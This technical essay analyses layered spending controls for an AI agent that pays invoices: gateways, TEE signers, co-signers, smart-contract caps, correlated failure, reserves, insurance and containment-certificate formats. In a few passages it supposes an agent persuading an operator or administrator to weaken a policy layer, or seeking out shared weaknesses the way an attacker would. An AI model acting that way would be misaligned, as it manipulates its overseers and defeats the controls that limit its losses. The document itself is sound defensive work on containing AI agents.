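The company keeps its money in the contract. Every payment requires the signer's signature, and payments above $5,000 also require the outside firm's. When the $7,000 invoice arrives, the agent sends a request to the gateway. The gateway compares the request with the purchase order and the delivery record, then issues a signed approval. The signer verifies this approval, checks the payment against the limits, and signs. The outside firm calls the supplier to confirm the payment address and adds its signature. The contract then checks the signatures and the caps, and sends the money.

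| Layer | A failure that only this layer catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gateway | A $4,000 bill for goods that never arrived | Any payment that doesn't go through the gateway |
| Signer in a TEE | A $4,000 payment that the gateway never approved | Any payment within the limits that the gateway wrongly approved |
| Co-signer at an outside firm | A $7,000 payment ordered by an intruder who controls the company's own systems | Payments of $5,000 or less |
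| Smart contract | A sixth $10,000 payment in a day, after someone has reset the signer's total | Fraud within the limits |

Because only one layer can catch each of these failures, the company doesn't get four chances to stop every bad payment.

### Layers on one route and separate routes

An attacker who uses the normal payment route has to get past every layer that could stop the payment. These layers are in series, so if they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failing.

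Separate routes to the same money have the opposite effect, because the attacker needs only one of them. If the chances of a theft through each route are q₁, q₂, … and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

Suppose the chance of a theft through the payment route is 0.01% a year, and the chance that someone steals the upgrade key, which can replace the contract's program, is 1%. The total is 1.01%. A new layer that made the payment route 20 times safer would reduce the total only to 1.00%. The upgrade key is also the more dangerous route because a replacement program can ignore any cap, as in the Bybit theft.

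The company can find the routes by listing every key, function and person that can move the money. For this account, the list would include contract upgrades, token allowances, the procedure for replacing a lost co-signer, and any exported copy of a key. Payments of $5,000 or less are also a separate route, because the outside firm never sees them.

### The expected-loss formula

*Trust Infrastructure for Probabilistic Agents* starts from a simple formula for a system with n layers:

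E[loss per action] = p_a × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × L.

Here p_a is the chance that an action is harmful, pᵢ is the chance that layer i fails to stop it, and L is the loss if the action gets through. In the essay's example, three independent layers each fail 5% of the time, so the chance that all three fail is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. If one action in 100 is harmful and would cause a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is just over one cent per action.

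The formula understates the loss if it treats layers that can't detect the problem as if they could. Only the gateway can recognize the fraudulent $4,000 bill, so the other layers have a miss rate of 100%. If the gateway misses 5% of such bills, the expected loss is $200 per bill. Assuming a 5% miss rate for all three layers would give 50 cents.

The essay rejects the formula for AI agents for three reasons. An agent that persuades its operator may defeat several layers at once. An agent's actions can also weaken a layer over time, making later failures more likely. And the probabilities change whenever someone updates the model or the controls. The essay replaces the product with a single term for the chance that all the layers fail together, but lists how to calculate that term as an unsolved problem.

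### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose 10% of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three. Each layer still fails 5% of the time, but this now consists of 0.5% from the shared cause and 4.5% from independent ones. The chance that all three fail is about

0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.0051,

which is some forty times the original figure. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change it, because the shared cause alone contributes 0.005. Halving the shared part would almost halve the total.

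Several layers of the company's design could fail from a shared cause. If one administrator's account manages both the gateway and the signer's server, a stolen password may defeat both. If the signer and the co-signer run in the same cloud, they depend on the same provider's staff, and if both use Intel's TEEs, the same hardware attack may work on each. The signer and co-signer may also use the same signing library and so share a flaw like BitForge. If the gateway and the outside firm look up payment addresses in the same database, one false entry defeats both checks.

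Reliability engineers call the shared part the beta factor. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, trace the method to Karl Fleming and describe it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems. It divides a component's total failure probability Q into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

The first part covers independent failures, and the second covers events that disable the whole group. β is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher for components that share their environment, design or maintenance.

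If there is no failure data, engineers can estimate β by scoring the design. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of control systems in nuclear power plants, uses a table with eight categories. The engineer gives each category a grade, adds up the corresponding points, and divides by 51,000. The worst grades throughout give a β of 0.3, and the best give 0.001. For three layers that each fail 5% of the time, the choice of β matters a great deal:

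| β | Chance that all three layers fail | Compared with independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000125 | – |
| 1% | 0.0006 | 5 times |
| 10% | 0.0051 | 41 times |
| 30% | 0.0150 | 120 times |

The method is crude. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, notes in its handbook that the method ignores events that disable only some of the components in a group, and that plant operators have mostly replaced it with finer models. Common-cause models generally assume that the components are equally reliable, which is unlikely for a TEE and an outside firm. Using different types of equipment helps, but the types may still share parts. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, which were meant to back each other up.

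Separation seems to help as well. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures at US nuclear plants, the NRC found that only 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. This is some support for putting the co-signer in another company, with its own administrators and equipment, though little can be inferred from pumps and generators about how much safer a payment system would be.

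### Why attackers change the calculation

A beta factor based on accidents can be far too low for attacks. Brown and Cox argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because attackers gather information and compare their options before acting. A thief or a capable agent could do the same. One administrator's account might be involved in 10% of accidental failures, but an attacker who knows that its password defeats three layers will try to steal that password first.

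Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.000125 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 12% chance of succeeding at least once. Software flaws are worse because once an attacker finds a request that gets through, it will usually work every time until someone fixes the flaw.

In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) defend using probability in security and find that some basic lessons from reliability engineering still apply. Their position is compatible with Brown and Cox's if the company uses the formula only to compare designs. The calculation is good evidence that removing a shared password reduces the risk of theft more than adding a fourth layer with the same password, but not that the chance of a theft is 0.51%.

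### What the containment bound leaves out

The containment bound doesn't need these probabilities because it counts only the agent-independent layers and assumes they hold. A sample certificate in Bound's *Certificate Schema* has a limit of $50,000 a day, a reserve of $150,000, and a stated containment bound of $50,000. The certificate runs from April 1 to June 1, 2026, which is 61 days, one more than its class allows.

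The schema defines the bound as the tightest agent-independent spending limit, so the bound has no time period, even though the limit renews every day. If a fault goes unnoticed for the certificate's whole term, the agent can lose 61 × $50,000 = $3.05 million without exceeding the limit, if the account holds that much or someone keeps refilling it. The reserve covers the first three days of these losses.

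How much the company loses depends on how long it takes to stop the payments. With a rolling cap, the maximum loss before payments stop at time T is

$50,000 × ⌈T / 24 hours⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

| Time until payments stop | Maximum loss | Share the reserve covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $50,000 | All |
| 3 days | $150,000 | All |
| 1 week | $350,000 | 43% |
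| 30 days | $1.5 million | 10% |
| 61 days | $3.05 million | 5% |

This time includes both noticing the problem and acting on it. Suppose the company compares its payments with its invoices every 24 hours and then needs up to 8 hours to reach the person with the pause key. It can lose at most $100,000, which the reserve covers. If it compares them only once a week, it can lose up to $400,000. In the sample certificate, only the operator can pause the contract, so a supplier that notices the fault first has to persuade the operator to act. Revoking the certificate would warn other counterparties but wouldn't by itself stop the payments.

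The company could also limit the total that leaves the account between checks. For example, the contract could stop making payments after $150,000 until the outside firm confirms that the earlier ones were genuine. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a related system that puts a price on each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. The price is deducted from a reserve budget, which shrinks as the agent uses its authority, whereas a daily cap allows the agent another $50,000 each day.

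The sample certificate also lists three agent-independent layers, which are the spending limit, the second signature and the pause function. All three are in the same contract, so a single flaw could disable them all. The second signature also adds less protection than it seems to, because the agent is one of the two signers. A counterparty who multiplied the three layers' failure probabilities would greatly underestimate the risk.

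### Expected loss and worst loss

If the contract itself fails, the daily cap no longer limits the loss. *Trust Infrastructure for Probabilistic Agents* covers this case with a separate condition:

L_max × P(all agent-independent layers fail) ≤ reserve.

Suppose the contract holds $2 million and there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker finds a flaw and takes everything. The left side is $10,000, so a $150,000 reserve passes, and it would still pass if the chance were 7%. But if the theft happens, the reserve leaves $1.85 million of the $2 million loss uncovered.

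The essay presents this condition as ensuring that the reserve can absorb the loss, but the inequality tests only the expected loss. Testing the expected loss makes sense for an insurer with many customers. Among 1,000 companies like this one, about five would lose $2 million each, or $10 million in total, and their combined reserves would be $150 million. But if all 1,000 used the same contract code, one flaw could cost them $2 billion at once.

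A counterparty dealing with a single company needs to consider the worst possible loss. One safe arrangement is to keep no more than $150,000 in the contract and have a person approve each refill. The reserve then covers the whole balance even if every layer fails, as long as the same flaw doesn't affect the contract that holds the reserve.

Many parties may also have claims on the same reserve. Bound's *Risk Function, Not Risk Score* leaves each counterparty to decide how much risk is acceptable, since an exchange that allows $500 trades needs less protection than a lender that extends $100,000 of credit. But if ten lenders each extend $100,000 and rely on the same $150,000 reserve, it can cover only 15% of the $1 million they lend.

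### Reserves and insurance

Bound's *The Trust Stack* requires reserves to be held in assets whose value doesn't depend on the agent's own ecosystem. If a company held its reserve in its own tokens and got into trouble, the tokens might be worthless when it had to pay claims.

Insurance can cover losses beyond the reserve. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng et al., 2026) proposes a standard for customers who let an AI agent handle their money. An underwriter estimates the risk, quotes a premium, and may require the agent's provider to put up collateral. In the paper's example, a customer wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars, and the underwriter asks the customer for a $0.20 premium and the provider for $1 in collateral. If a failure covered by the policy occurs, the collateral covers the loss first and the underwriter pays the rest, up to the policy's limit. A third party holds the agent's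 own fee in escrow until the job succeeds.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the premium equaled the underwriter's expected loss, customers chose cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. Such a premium earns no profit on average, so the underwriter has no surplus to absorb a run of bad luck. Adding 10% to the premium kept the underwriter solvent. When the premium was doubled, customers chose cover for 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

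When the underwriter failed to recognize risky jobs, cover became so cheap that customers chose it for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter's final deficit was almost 50 times as large as with accurate estimates. The simulation wasn't based on real failure rates, and it treated failures as independent, so it leaves out the danger of many claims at once. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is estimating the risk, since the payment procedures already exist.

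For the company's contract, suppose an insurer covers the $1.85 million above the reserve and treats the earlier probabilities as annual. The expected loss is about $230 a year if the layers are independent and about $9,400 if 10% of their failures have a shared cause. An insurer that can't tell which figure is more accurate has little basis for setting a premium.

Researchers also disagree about which evidence should determine the price. Bound argues for basing it on the quality of the containment rather than the agent's past behavior, because a model update can make that record irrelevant. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) instead bases its loss estimates on an agent's observed behavior, where it runs and what its customers stand to lose. Past behavior is probably more useful for estimating frequent small losses, such as bills that the gateway wrongly approves, but it gives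 almost no information about a contract flaw that nobody has exploited yet.

The company may already have some insurance without knowing whether it applies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include many people from the insurance industry, finds that most cover for AI agents is "silent", meaning that it comes from existing cyber and liability policies whose premiums don't reflect the risk. Insurers have begun to add exclusions. The report also warns that statistical models based on past claims will lag behind agents' abilities, and suggests using performance tests to help set premiums.

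Shared causes of failure affect insurers too. According to Trout and colleagues, three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a fault in one provider's model could lead to claims from thousands of customers. They advise insurers to exclude such losses for now. A company may therefore be uninsured when a bad model update makes its agent and many others fail together. The sample certificate lists no insurer, so its counterparties can rely only on the reserve.

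### The cost of tight limits

Lower limits reduce all these figures, but they also make the agent less useful. As *Trust Infrastructure for Probabilistic Agents* points out, an agent that can spend $1 a day is very safe and useless. If the company cut its daily cap from $50,000 to $10,000, the most it could lose in 61 days would fall to $610,000. But the agent could no longer pay a $7,000 invoice and a $4,000 invoice on the same day, and a supplier might charge for the delay.

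Extra layers also add downtime, as a second co-signer does. If the gateway, the signer and the outside firm are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, the agent can't make payments above $5,000 for roughly 21 hours a month.

The company can often reduce its risk more cheaply by setting different limits for different payments. It could allow $50,000 a day to suppliers it has paid before and only $5,000 a day to new ones. A forged invoice from a stranger could cost at most $5,000 a day, and regular bills would still go through.

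## Recording each mechanism in a certificate

A counterparty can estimate its possible loss only if it knows which limits apply to the agent and what enforces each one. The Containment Certificate Protocol is a format for publishing that information. Bound's *Product Requirements Document* (April 2026) set out version 0.1 as a working draft, and Bound's documentation now describes version 0.2.

The protocol is still a prototype. ETHGlobal's *Find a Project* lists it as an entry in a 2026 programming competition in Cannes. Bound's *Deployed Contracts* gives the addresses of six contracts, all on Hedera's test network, and of an imitation of USDC, a dollar stablecoin, so the reserve behind a certificate there contains no real money. Bound (2026) reports that all nine integration tests passed and that Sourcify, a service that compares published source code with the program on a chain, has verified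 all six contracts. Its next steps still include formal verification, security audits and a launch on a main network.

### The constraint record in versions 0.1 and 0.2

A certificate is a structured text file that software can read, and its main part is a list of constraints. In version 0.1, the record for the company's daily cap would contain these fields, along with an identifier:

| Field | Meaning | Value for the daily cap |
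|---|---|---|
| type | One of five kinds of rule | MAX_PERIODIC_LOSS |
| value, denomination | The amount and its unit | 50000, USDC |
| period | The length of the period in seconds | 86400 |
| enforcement | SMART_CONTRACT, TEE, HSM, MPC or OFF_CHAIN | SMART_CONTRACT |
| contract_address | The contract's location, if there is one | An address |
| formally_verified, verification_proof_uri | Whether a proof exists, and a link to it | true, a link |
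| agent_independent | Whether the agent is unable to weaken the rule | true |

This version also has types for the company's other two rules. The $10,000 cap would be a MAX_SINGLE_ACTION_LOSS, and the requirement for a second signature above $5,000 would be a HUMAN_OVERSIGHT_THRESHOLD. The remaining types cover which actions the agent may take and how long someone has to reverse a payment.

Version 0.1 keeps the rule and the mechanism in separate fields, so a company that moves its cap from a smart contract to a TEE can keep the same type and amount. Version 0.2 only partly separates them. Some of its seven types, such as SPENDING_LIMIT, describe a rule, while others, such as EXECUTION_ENVIRONMENT and KILL_SWITCH, describe a mechanism.

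Version 0.2 expands the enforcement field into a group of fields for the mechanism, the contract's address and the function that applies the rule. The documented fields no longer include the link to a proof. Version 0.1 had a flag for whether a TEE attested the model's version, but now the operator names the model and its version, and the certificate verifies neither. Version 0.2 also adds three classes of certificate, with minimum reserves of one, three and five times the maximum loss per period. These classes address the first draft's open question of whether an agent that handles $100 a day needs the same scrutiny as one that handles $1 million.

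The new version defines a spending limit as a maximum per period, so it has no type for a cap on single payments. Bound's sample certificate leaves out the $10,000 cap, although the contract enforces it. Recording the cap as a spending limit would be worse, because the containment bound must equal the tightest agent-independent spending limit. The stated bound would fall to $10,000, but the agent could still lose $50,000 a day. An operator could lower the stated bound further by adding an hourly limit of $3,000.

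Human approval no longer has its own type either. Bound's guide to publishing a certificate still gives off-chain approval above $500 as an example constraint, but none of the seven types clearly fits it.

### Five records for one cap

The following records express the $50,000 cap in version 0.2's layout, with version 0.1's names for the mechanisms. A plus sign marks an addition that neither version documents, and a tilde marks a field that only version 0.1 has. The first record is for a smart contract:

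```
  "type": "SPENDING_LIMIT",
  "value": {
    "amount": "50000",
    "denomination": "USDC",
    "period": "DAY",
+   "window": "rolling 24 hours"
  },
  "enforcement": {
    "mechanism": "SMART_CONTRACT",
    "contract_address": "0x...",
    "function_selector": "0x...",
+   "code_hash": "0x...",
+   "can_change": [
+     {"who": "operator", "power": "raise the cap", "delay": "7 days"},
+     {"who": "nobody", "power": "replace the code"}
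+   ]
  },
  "formally_verified": true,
~ "verification_proof_uri": "...",
+ "proved_property": "no 24-hour total exceeds 50,000",
  "agent_independent": true
```

The record should specify the type of window because a daily cap that resets at midnight allows larger losses than one measured over a rolling 24 hours. A counterparty can check the record by hashing the program at the contract's address and comparing the result with the recorded code hash. If the contract is a proxy, its rules are in a second program that can be replaced without changing the program at that address, so the record also needs the second program's hash. The list of people who can change the contract should include everyone with an administrator key and state the delay before a change takes effect.

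The function selector is a four-byte code that identifies one function in the contract. In Bound's sample, it identifies a token's standard transfer function. A counterparty should check that the spending contract has such a function and that the function applies the cap. The counterparty also needs to know which property the proof covers.

The other four records would have the same type and value, so these samples start at the enforcement field. For a signer in a TEE:

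```
  "enforcement": {
    "mechanism": "TEE",
+   "platform": "Intel TDX",
+   "measurement": "...",
+   "minimum_firmware": "...",
+   "debug_mode": "off",
+   "account_key": "...",
+   "attestation_endpoint": "...",
+   "host": {"administrator": "cloud provider", "evidence": "..."},
+   "running_total": "counter at an outside firm",
+   "can_change": [
+     {"who": "operator and outside firm together",
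+      "power": "approve a new measurement", "delay": "7 days"}
+   ]
  },
  "agent_independent": true
```

The record gives an endpoint where the counterparty can request a fresh attestation, because a stored one would show only that the program was running when the company made the certificate. The debug setting matters because many TEEs have a mode that lets developers read a program's memory, including any secret keys in it.

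Even a fresh attestation can't prove who has physical access to the machine or how the signer protects its running total from a restart. The host entry needs separate evidence, such as a statement signed by the cloud provider. A reviewer can confirm from the source code that the signer uses the outside counter, but the firm that runs the counter also has to confirm that nobody can reset it.

For an HSM that runs its own policy program, the record could be:

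```
  "enforcement": {
    "mechanism": "HSM",
+   "model_and_firmware": "...",
+   "validation": "FIPS 140-3 Level 3, certificate number ...",
+   "key_attestation": "...",
+   "policy_hash": "...",
+   "policy_runs_in": "HSM",
+   "devices": 2,
+   "shared_total": true,
+   "can_change": [
+     {"who": "3 of 5 directors", "power": "edit the policy",
+      "delay": "none"}
+   ]
  },
  "agent_independent": true
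```

The counterparty can itself check the validation and the key attestation. The policy hash is harder to check because a typical key attestation covers only the key. The hash is good evidence if the HSM signs a statement that includes it. Otherwise, the counterparty has to rely on an auditor who has inspected the device.

The validation also does not cover much of the software around the device. The security blog Unmitigated Risk describes a review of security documents for many validated modules. The review found that the modules often depend on startup software, operating systems and update programs outside the validated boundary. A flaw in one of these might affect the HSM without changing its validation certificate.

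For a key that three parties share through MPC:

```
  "enforcement": {
    "mechanism": "MPC",
+   "t": 2,
+   "n": 3,
+   "protocol_and_library": "...",
+   "parties": [
+     {"holder": "agent's server", "controlled_by": "operator",
+      "checks_cap": false},
+     {"holder": "finance server", "controlled_by": "operator",
+      "checks_cap": true},
+     {"holder": "outside firm", "controlled_by": "outside firm",
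+      "checks_cap": true}
+   ],
+   "shared_total": true
  },
  "agent_independent": true
```

At least n − t + 1 parties have to check the cap, which here means two. The finance server and the outside firm both do, so the agent can't get a second signature on an excessive payment. But signing takes only two of the three shares, and the operator controls two, so it could change the finance server's rules and empty the account without the outside firm. The agent-independent flag is correct, but the arrangement doesn't protect a supplier from the company. Requiring all three signatures would fix this, but any one party could then block payments.

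The blockchain shows only an ordinary signature and none of these entries, so each party should sign its own entry and state in it who owns the cloud account its server runs in. Such a statement would have given Multichain's customers something to check, although a dishonest party could still lie.

The last record is for a policy gateway that the company runs on its own server:

```
  "enforcement": {
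    "mechanism": "OFF_CHAIN",
+   "run_by": "operator",
+   "policy_hash": "...",
+   "running_total": "one database for all agents",
+   "can_change": [
+     {"who": "any two administrators", "power": "edit the policy",
+      "delay": "none"}
+   ],
+   "audit": {"auditor": "...", "date": "2026-11-02", "report": "..."}
  },
  "agent_independent": false
```

The policy hash commits the company to one text without making it public. An auditor can ask for the policy, hash it, and check that the result matches the hash in the certificate. But the hash doesn't prove that the gateway uses this policy, or that every payment goes through the gateway. The audit has to cover both, and its findings apply only to the day of the audit.

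IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a draft protocol for limiting what an agent may spend or do, lists the trust assumptions behind such a system. The database has to process requests one at a time and keep its records, and the software that carries out each action has to report the outcome accurately. The draft also requires everything that draws on the same allowance to use one shared record. An off-chain record that named these components would at least show an auditor what to check.

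The gateway's flag is false because the agent might persuade an administrator to change the policy. Version 0.2 requires every certificate to have at least one agent-independent constraint, so a company whose only limit was in this gateway couldn't publish a valid certificate.

### Weaknesses in the schema

Almost every useful line in the TEE, HSM and MPC records is an addition to version 0.2, which has a field for a contract's address but documents none for a TEE measurement, an HSM's policy or an MPC threshold. An operator could use the threshold and list of signers in its MULTI_SIG type for MPC, but the signers in the sample certificate are listed only as "agent" and "ledger", with no public keys and no indication of who controls them.

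Bound's *Protocol Lifecycle* tells auditors to examine TEE attestation, HSM configuration and MPC thresholds. The findings go into a report, and the certificate contains only a link to it. A person can read the report, but a counterparty's software can't compare the signer's current measurement with the one the auditor approved unless the report lists the approved measurement in a form the software can parse.

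Bound classes the EXECUTION_ENVIRONMENT type as agent-independent because attestation proves which code is running and the agent can't change its environment from inside. But a TEE that contains the whole agent doesn't limit the agent's spending. The record should have to name the rule that the attested program enforces. If the program enforces none, the TEE may still provide privacy or proof of identity, but it doesn't limit the loss.

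Such a record could mislead a counterparty that counts layers. Bound's sample Python code requires at least two agent-independent layers, so a spending cap and a TEE without any limit would pass. The code also rejects an agent if its containment bound is lower than the payment, so for a $7,000 payment it would accept a $5 million bound and reject a $5,000 one. According to Bound's verification guide, the registry's own function does the opposite and accepts only bounds within the counterparty's tolerance. A developer who copied the Python code to limit losses would favor the agents that can lose the most.

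The agent-independent flag doesn't show how much depends on the operator. In Bound's design, the operator's Ledger key can change all three spending settings, but the flag would be the same if nobody could change them. The flag also doesn't show how fully outsiders can audit a mechanism, although *Trust Infrastructure for Probabilistic Agents*, the essay behind the protocol, acknowledges that they can audit smart contracts more fully than TEEs or HSMs. A list of who can change each rule, and how quickly, would give a supplier much more information than a yes or no.

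Automated checks leave out even more. The registry's function checks the certificate's class, status, expiry and bound, but not the individual constraints. Bound's *ERC-8004 & x402 Integration* describes how a service could make the same checks before accepting an agent's payment through x402, a protocol for automatic payments on the web. The service can require a minimum class and a maximum bound, but it has no standard way to require a cap in a smart contract or a week's notice before anyone raises the cap.

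Bound's sample certificate also breaks some of the protocol's rules. It runs a day longer than its class allows, so software that applied the expiry rule would reject it. It marks the spending limit as formally verified, although the project lists formal verification as future work. The address it gives for the auditor belongs to Bound's staking contract, which holds auditors' deposits and cannot sign because it has no private key. These are small mistakes in a demonstration, but they suggest that nobody ran the sample through a complete validator. Developers often copy samples, so a corrected one would be worth publishing before anyone uses the format for real money.

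### Agent certificates based on X.509

X.509 is the format of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Several people have written Internet-Drafts that propose extending it to AI agents. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. The proposed certificates would mainly record who an agent is and what it may do.

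*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) defines a certificate that records an agent's trust level, from 0 to 4, and a list of capabilities such as "read_data" and "pay". The certificate also names the agent's owner and can give an address for shutting the agent down. Ordinary payments require level 3. Level 4 covers large payments and requires human approval for them. The draft doesn't define "large" or provide a field for an amount, even though its problem statement includes the lack of a standard way to require human approval for payments above a threshold.

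The organization that issues the certificate doesn't have to check whether the capabilities make sense. In the draft's example, a purchasing agent has trust level 2, but its certificate lists the capabilities to make purchases and approve orders, which both require level 3. A company that followed the draft's rules would refuse those actions. An empty list means that only the trust level restricts the agent, which is risky if someone forgets to fill the list in.

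*AI Agent Identity Certificate (AIC) Extension for X.509 v3* (Wei, 2026) focuses on who authorized the agent. That person or organization signs a statement, valid for at most a day, of the agent's capabilities and constraints. The draft's example constraints restrict the agent's network addresses, its number of simultaneous connections and the hours when it may work. Capabilities can also have parameters. In one example, an agent is allowed to read 1,000 rows of a database, and its request for 5,000 fails. A payment system could set a $10,000 maximum in a similar way.

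The $50,000 daily cap is harder to record in the certificate. Wei leaves rate limits to the gateway that receives the agent's requests, and the gateway checks the certificate's constraints when the agent connects, when the amount it will spend is still unknown. By default, a gateway ignores any constraint it doesn't recognize and logs a warning. If the company created its own constraint for the daily cap, a supplier's gateway might let the agent connect without enforcing it.

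In both designs, software that doesn't understand the agent extension can ignore it and still accept the certificate. This makes the formats easier to adopt, but the restrictions apply only where the receiving software checks them. A third draft, IETF's *AGTP-CERT* (2026), also ties an agent's declared permissions to its certificate and adds a public log of the certificates issued. The log can help people notice a false certificate but doesn't stop a payment.

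### Attestation tokens and identity documents

The IETF has a more established format for the evidence that a TEE produces. *RFC 9711*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines the Entity Attestation Token, a signed set of statements about a device and its condition. These can include the hardware model, the software's name and version, the debug status, and a random number that shows the token is fresh. The RFC became a Proposed Standard in April 2025, so it has IETF approval, unlike the agent drafts.

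Different devices need different statements, so an industry can define a profile that makes some of them mandatory. The profile from the Open Compute Project, a group that develops data-center hardware, requires the random number, the debug status, the measurements and the profile's identifier. A similar profile for payment signers could add the account's public key. The company's TEE record could then point to a standard token instead of defining its own fields for the same information.

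The token would identify the signing program but not describe its rules. If the measurement matched a published program with a $50,000 cap, the counterparty could work out that the cap applied, but only with the source code or a reviewer it trusted.

The Agent Identity Document, which Grigor and colleagues proposed in *VET Your Agent*, covers the model and all the tools that an agent uses. For a model M and tools T₁, …, Tₙ, the document is

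AID = ((M, V_M), (T₁, V₁), …, (Tₙ, Vₙ)),

where each V contains the information needed to verify that component's output. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document, so switching to another model produces a new identifier. In Bound's certificate, by contrast, the model's version is only a disclosure by the operator.

The paper's sample document describes a trading agent that calls OpenAI's GPT-4o over the internet. A third party called a notary takes part in the encrypted connection without seeing the text, then signs a commitment to the exchange. The document gives the notary's public key, so a verifier can check that the reply came from OpenAI's server. A seven-member committee verifies the prices that the agent's one tool supplies, and the document records the committee's size and how many faults it can tolerate. An MPC record needs similar information.

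Grigor and colleagues prove that an agent's combined evidence is sound only against attackers that every component's proof system can withstand. If the model's replies rely on a notary and the price feed relies on a TEE, an attacker who breaks the TEE can forge prices even if the notary is honest. The proofs also differ greatly in speed. They estimate that notarized connections take about two to five times as long as direct ones, while purely cryptographic proofs of a computation take 100 to 10,000 times as long as the computation.

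These proofs authenticate what the agent did, whether or not it was allowed, so even a prohibited $60,000 payment could have a valid record. But the document's structure would suit a containment certificate, because it puts the verification data next to each component and doesn't assume that every mechanism has a contract address.

### The Ethereum agent registry

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. An agent's registration file lists its name, the addresses of its services and the kinds of evidence it supports. The example in Ethereum's *ERC-8004* lists reputation, financial guarantees and TEE attestation. A counterparty that sees the label "tee-attestation" knows it can ask for an attestation, but not which program to expect or what that program limits.

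The standard also lets an agent ask an outside validator to assess its work. According to IQ.wiki's *ERC-8004*, the validator returns a score from 0 to 100 and may link to a report. If the company's signer scored 90, a supplier would have to read the report to learn whether the validator had tested the daily cap or only confirmed that the server was online.

Checking an attestation on the blockchain may also be impractical. In the proposal's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a developer warned that the computation could easily exceed the network's limit and recommended checking attestations in batches off the blockchain. That would reduce the computation on the blockchain, but the contract would then rely on the honesty of whoever reported the results, unless they came with a proof that it could check. Another participant in the thread objected that the standard is essentially a directory of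 services and provides less than promised.

ERC-8004 is considerably ahead of Bound's registry as a directory. *erc8004 0.4.1*, a software kit for developers, includes settings for 30 networks. Cronian and Johnson also treat registration and enforcement as separate layers. In their design, ERC-8004 identifies the agent, and a wallet that follows their own standard applies the spending policy.

| Format | Can it express the $50,000 daily cap? | Evidence about what enforces it |
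|---|---|---|
| Bound's certificate, version 0.2 | Yes, but not whether the window is rolling | A contract's address, and an auditor's report for anything else |
| Sharif's X.509 profile | No | None |
| Wei's X.509 extension | Only with a custom rule that gateways may ignore | None, since enforcement is up to the gateway |
| RFC 9711 token | Not in its standard fields | Signed facts about the device and its software |
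| Agent Identity Document | No | Data for verifying outputs, but not limits |
| ERC-8004 | No | A label for TEE attestation, or a validator's score |

A company could use several of these formats together. An X.509 certificate could identify the company, an attestation token could identify its signing program, and a containment certificate could give the cap and the reserve. Bound's first draft proposes linking to its certificates from ERC-8004 registrations. All the documents would have to refer to the same payment account. Otherwise, the company could present a genuine attestation for a signer that controls an almost empty account and let the agent spend from another one.

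## Keeping a certificate true after it is issued

A containment certificate describes an agent's controls on the day somebody checked them. The next day, the operator might raise the cap, move the signer to another cloud account or replace a co-signer. Bound's *Auditor Workflow* calls an auditor's signature a "point-in-time attestation" and requires a new audit and a new certificate after any material change. But often only the operator knows about the change. Bound lists stale certificates among the protocol's risks. Under its April 2026 plan, re-attestation would not become automatic until the last phase of development.

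### What a counterparty can recheck

How much a counterparty can check just before a deal depends on what enforces the cap.

| Mechanism | What the counterparty can recheck | What it has to take from an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | The code, the limits, the balance and any pending change | That the code has no flaws and the money has no other way out |
| TEE | The program's measurement, the firmware version and the account's key | Who can reach the machine, and whether a restart can reset the running total |
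| HSM | The key attestation and the status of the FIPS certificate | The spending policy, and who can edit it or log in |
| MPC | The account's public key | Whether separate people control the shares, and which of them check the cap |
| Off-chain control | Usually nothing | The rule, the running total, and whether every payment passes through the check |

Software can do the blockchain checks automatically. According to Bound's *Verify a Certificate*, it can query the registry to check whether a certificate is active, which takes about 50 milliseconds. It can also read the reserve's balance, look up the auditor's stake and the number of successful challenges against that auditor, and follow a feed of blocked payments and new challenges.

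The registry's record may still be out of date, because it stores the containment bound as a number and the documented interface has no function for updating it. If the operator used its Ledger key to raise the cap from $50,000 to $5 million, the registry might still show $50,000. The counterparty should therefore read the cap from the spending contract.

An auditor could check an HSM policy or an off-chain rule by repeating the company's own $10,001 test at random times and publishing the results. Each result would cover only the moment of the test and the payment route used.

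### From audit to settlement

Bound's *Protocol Explained* describes three classes of certificate. C1 certificates last up to 90 days and need no outside auditor. C2 certificates last up to 60 days and need an independent audit. C3 certificates last up to 30 days and need formal verification as well as an audit of the whole system. The company's $50,000 cap is in class C2, for which Bound gives this typical timeline:

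1. In the first two weeks, the operator builds the controls, locks the reserve and puts the auditor's fee in escrow.
2. From day 14 to day 21, the auditor examines the limits, permissions, reserve, execution environment and recovery mechanisms, then signs the certificate and locks a stake.
3. On day 22, the operator publishes the certificate on IPFS, a storage network that derives each file's address from its hash, and records the address in the registry.
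4. Until day 82, counterparties can check the certificate and rely on it. The operator can revoke it at any time.
5. On day 82 the certificate expires. Challenges remain possible for another 14 days.
6. On day 96, if no challenge has succeeded, the reserve and the stake unlock and the auditor collects the fee.

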